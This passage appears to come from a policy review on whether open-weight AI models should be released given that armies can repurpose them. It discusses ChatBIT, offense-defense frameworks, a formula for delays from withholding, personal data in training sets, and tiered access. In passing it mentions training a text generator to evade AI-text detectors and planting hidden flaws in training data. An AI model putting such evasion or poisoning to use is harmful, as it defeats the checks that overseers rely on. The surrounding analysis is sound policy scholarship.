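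Their paper does not work through a military case, but its questions can be applied to one. If a developer publishes a language model that an army could turn into a chatbot for staff officers, China's army gains little, because it can already choose among several Chinese models. An army with competent programmers and no domestic AI industry gains the most. Using the model is easy, as the ChatBIT team showed. A rival army has no vulnerability to patch, so its only real answer is to adopt a similar tool, which it can do by downloading the same model. Release makes both staffs somewhat faster and gives neither an obvious advantage, so the case for withholding the model on these grounds is weak.

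The case for release is weaker for an image model that an army could train to recognise vehicles in drone video. Large armies could again manage without it, and PLA researchers were already shrinking such models to fit on drones in 2024. An army would also need labelled pictures of enemy vehicles, which a general release would not include. But the countermeasures are much worse. An army has to fit camouflage and decoys vehicle by vehicle, and its enemy can retrain the model on photographs of the new camouflage. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed the same problem with software that detects machine-written text, because a developer can train a text generator to evade it. Civilians have no countermeasure if the model mistakes their car for a military truck. Publication helps the defender a little, since engineers can test camouflage against the public model, though the enemy's adapted version may behave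 differently.

The method therefore distinguishes between two models that would both pass a review based on biology's seven outcomes, which is an advantage over copying DURC. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging the family of models that a release is likely to lead to. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 objected that its text was hard to steer, but later research soon began to fix that. A developer who checked only whether today's image model could find a tank would likewise overlook what later models might do.

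The method also fits armies badly because it needs an attacker and a defender, and each army in a war is both. The examples above work only because they assume which side is attacking. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude "structural risks" such as military instability from their analysis and do not weigh the benefits of publication outside security, so they would not claim that their method settles whether a model should be released.

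Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the question of whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway into a formula. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and each group looks for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model or downloading a foreign one. If a group finds substitutes at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model would give it one at once, so the capability that release adds is

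usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, release would add 39 per cent of the model's usefulness to the adversaries and 50 per cent to the defenders, so withholding it would delay the defenders more. An army that would get a substitute in three months on average would gain only about 2 per cent, and the PLA is roughly in that position for staff work. Petty criminals with no other way to get such a model would gain nearly all of its usefulness.

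The last group is the main reason Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Adding many more small attackers and being unable to recall the weights can outweigh the defenders' gain. Commey compared four policies, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted release, and each came out best for some values of the inputs. The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for any army. The formula is still useful because it shows that, to justify withholding a model from a foreign military, someone must believe the military could not soon find an adequate substitute. That is much easier to believe of a model far ahead of every open rival than of one like Llama.

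### Present weapons and hypothetical ones

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, think the comparison with biology has done harm. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that officials and companies have concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target selection and reconnaissance. Their main examples are three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which used personal data to help select targets in Gaza and, they write, contributed to a significant civilian death toll.

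Recent rules and tests support the complaint about neglect. President Biden's definition of a dual-use model left out ordinary military work, and so did the tests that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss and Meta reported for Muse Glimmer. Hacking by AI is no longer hypothetical, but surveillance and targeting are still missing from the rules and tests.

Khlaaf and colleagues add the less familiar claim that personal data is a military ingredient and should be guarded as closely as data about pathogens or nuclear material. Developers train general models on text and images from the internet, which include a great deal about private individuals. An adversary could use such a model to infer who people are or what they do, or extract pieces of the training data from its answers.

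They therefore propose that policymakers treat personal data in training sets as a security risk and limit the flow of citizens' data to adversaries, including through models trained on it. Anyone who uses AI in defence should be able to trace the data and labour behind it. Governments should consider whether armed forces can build their own models independently of commercial ones. They should also stop their agencies from using models to avoid needing a warrant.

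These measures would place a heavy burden on open models, which Khlaaf and colleagues do not dwell on. Developers would have to remove personal data from trillions of tokens before training, because they cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Making a finished model forget data is no substitute, since research that Khlaaf and colleagues cite found that these methods can expose the data they are meant to erase. The limit on data flows would be an even greater burden. Nearly every language model learns from web pages that mention people, so restricting exports of such models could require a licence for almost any open release. The NTIA declined to recommend anything so broad. Building models only for armed forces would also deprive the Pentagon of the cheap competition among suppliers that Dahlgren valued, though such models might be safer, because outsiders could not have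 planted a hidden flaw in the training data.

They dismiss limits on publishing weights because attackers can copy models and training data through a closed model's answers. If that makes such limits futile, it is hard to see why their proposed limits on models trained on personal data would work better. But the research they cite on this copying recovered only part of a commercial model, and the PLA's known distillation projects copied narrow skills.

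Khlaaf and colleagues' argument is weakest where it links a chatbot's training data to an actual target list. They acknowledge that none of the three Israeli systems is a foundation model. An army that wants to find a particular person will rely mostly on its own intercepts, phone records and purchased data, and removing personal data from Llama's training set would not affect these. A general model can still help an army sort through such files, but that takes skill with language more than knowledge of private people. So removing personal data would be good for privacy but would probably do little about targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues are more convincing about what is wrong with the present debate than about the remedy.

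### If all research is dual use

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security in science, doubts that biology's oversight system works well enough to copy. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he describes researchers at an American drug company who built AI models to predict whether a molecule would be toxic. They had worked for years without considering misuse until they were invited to speak at a security conference. They then found that the same software could propose thousands of probably lethal molecules in a few hours.

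American reviewers would not have caught this project, because it involved none of the pathogens they were watching for. Evans argues that this is typical, because officials spend most of their effort on research they already know might be dangerous, so new dangers are most likely to arise where nobody is looking. He blames the view that science is separate from society, and that good people do good research and the government only needs to keep bad people out.

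Evans wants everyone to start by assuming that all research is dual use, and to build attention to security into training, funding and peer review. Some of this already happens. The iGEM competition teaches thousands of students a year to consider the social side of their synthetic biology projects, and the Energy Department's genome institute includes security and ethics specialists among its reviewers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set up advisory groups on legal, ethical and dual-use questions while planning its programmes, and these have changed its calls for proposals. The DARPA example deserves more notice than Evans gives it, because it shows a military funder taking advice on the consequences of its own research before paying for it. Such a group could ask what a defence ministry plans to do with an open model, which no outside reviewer can do.

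A reviewer who treats everything as dual use still has to decide what to look at first. The NSABB narrowed its definition for this reason, and Evans concedes that lists keep a limited but essential role. His remedy also suits people who have not thought about misuse. But Meta had considered military use and banned it before anyone built ChatBIT, and the PLA's researchers intended it.

But Evans also asks whose security a system of rules protects and whose it undermines. Biologists could mostly ignore this question, but it is unavoidable when two rival armies can download the same model. The Fink report, the DURC policies and the company tests that followed them give no guidance on it.

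### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who value open models, also borrow from biology. They propose that developers open a model in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, as with data from the UK Biobank or dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data. Other users could work with it in a "sandbox", a protected environment, without receiving the weights. Some models might never be opened. Government safety institutes would work out the thresholds with outside specialists, much as the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban takes advice from a scientific board.

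This is more practical than a simple choice between open and closed, and it preserves most of what universities and small firms like about open models. The report also recommends research into safeguards that survive modification, which it describes as at an early stage.

The biomedical precedent has drawbacks that the proposal does not address. The NIH uses committees of its own staff to screen requests for human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have waited months for an answer, complained of arbitrary decisions and found it hard or impossible to appeal. Vetting also has to work every time, as Meta found when someone leaked the first LLaMA.

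Tiers would not have stopped ChatBIT either. Özcan and colleagues cite the military use of Llama as proof that licences are hard to enforce, but the dangers they discuss most are pathogens, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model that is good at summarising reports would fall below any threshold for those dangers and go into the open tier. Özcan and colleagues want enforceable standards behind the tiers, but they expect formal international ones to come slowly. Until someone enforces the standards, a company that disagreed with the thresholds could publish its model anyway.

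*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) starts from the opposite worry, that restriction pushes the problem into places where governments can see and control less. It likens weights to encryption software, which spreads as a file, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. It recommends governing chips instead, with mechanisms that let outsiders verify how the chips are used. The comparison with encryption is apt, but fine-tuning a model like ChatBIT's takes so little computing power that chip inspectors would not notice it.

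### The missing army in newer comparisons

Since 2025, writers who compare the two fields have mostly focused on AI used in biology. The most careful of these comparisons, by Bloomfield and colleagues, draws four lessons from decades of American oversight. Rules should be clear enough that scientists need not guess what an experiment might "reasonably" produce. A neutral body should enforce them, because the NIH both funds scientists and oversees them. Researchers should get a decision by a fixed date and be able to appeal it. The rules should apply to everyone, whether or not the government funds their work.

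They apply these lessons to data, proposing five levels of control for newly created data about pathogens. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and stay unrestricted, while scientists could use the most sensitive kinds only inside secure computing systems. As evidence, they cite biological models that performed worse on virus-related tasks when developers left certain virus data out of the training set. They also argue that controlling the most dangerous data would let developers publish biological models with less worry. Few other proposed restrictions would make open release easier.

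Nothing similar is available for military repurposing. Producing good pathogen data takes laboratories and expertise, so a regulator knows where to look. The data that turns a general model into a military one either belongs to the army that wants the model or comes from public sources, like the 100,000 dialogues used to train ChatBIT. But the four lessons would apply to almost any review of AI releases. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 violated at least the first lesson, because the company did not know the standard in advance.

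Chan and colleagues also focus on biology. They call for review before research begins and while it continues, and cite a study that interviewed 130 people in universities, government, industry and policy, of whom 76 per cent called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern and 74 per cent wanted clearer standards. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends biosecurity in general terms as a source of lessons about access, publication and research culture. Little of this newer work discusses armed forces, even though the ChatBIT paper had made military repurposing of open models a public issue by the end of 2024.

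Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that institutions should have a binding veto over military uses of AI research, citing nuclear inspections and the ethics boards that approve medical experiments on people as precedents. They identify points where someone could refuse, such as when a university accepts a military grant or signs a partnership with a defence firm. A committee would intervene when it found a credible risk, such as weapons use, and its decisions could be appealed. People affected by these uses, including communities under surveillance, would sit on the committee with full voting power.

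The precedents are well chosen in one respect, because an ethics board can stop a medical experiment, whereas the NSABB could only advise. But those boards review whether researchers treat their subjects properly, and rarely whether a result might later help an army. The argument also relies on a toy model that assumes its conclusion. Sahoo and colleagues calculate how much responsibility anyone can enforce along a chain of n institutions as αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each coordinates with the next. This gives 13 per cent for six institutions and an α of 0.95, but with a veto they set the figure at 100 per cent by assumption.

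The larger problem for open models is that the veto covers "transfer and deployment (not inquiry or publication)", to protect academic freedom. Publishing a model's weights, however, also transfers the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the result in the American case. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on the government's use of its closed models, which ruled out mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Officials who run gpt-oss on an isolated classified network have no such terms to negotiate, because OpenAI is not involved. Similarly, if a university committee vetoed a contract with a weapons maker, the company could still download any model the university had published.
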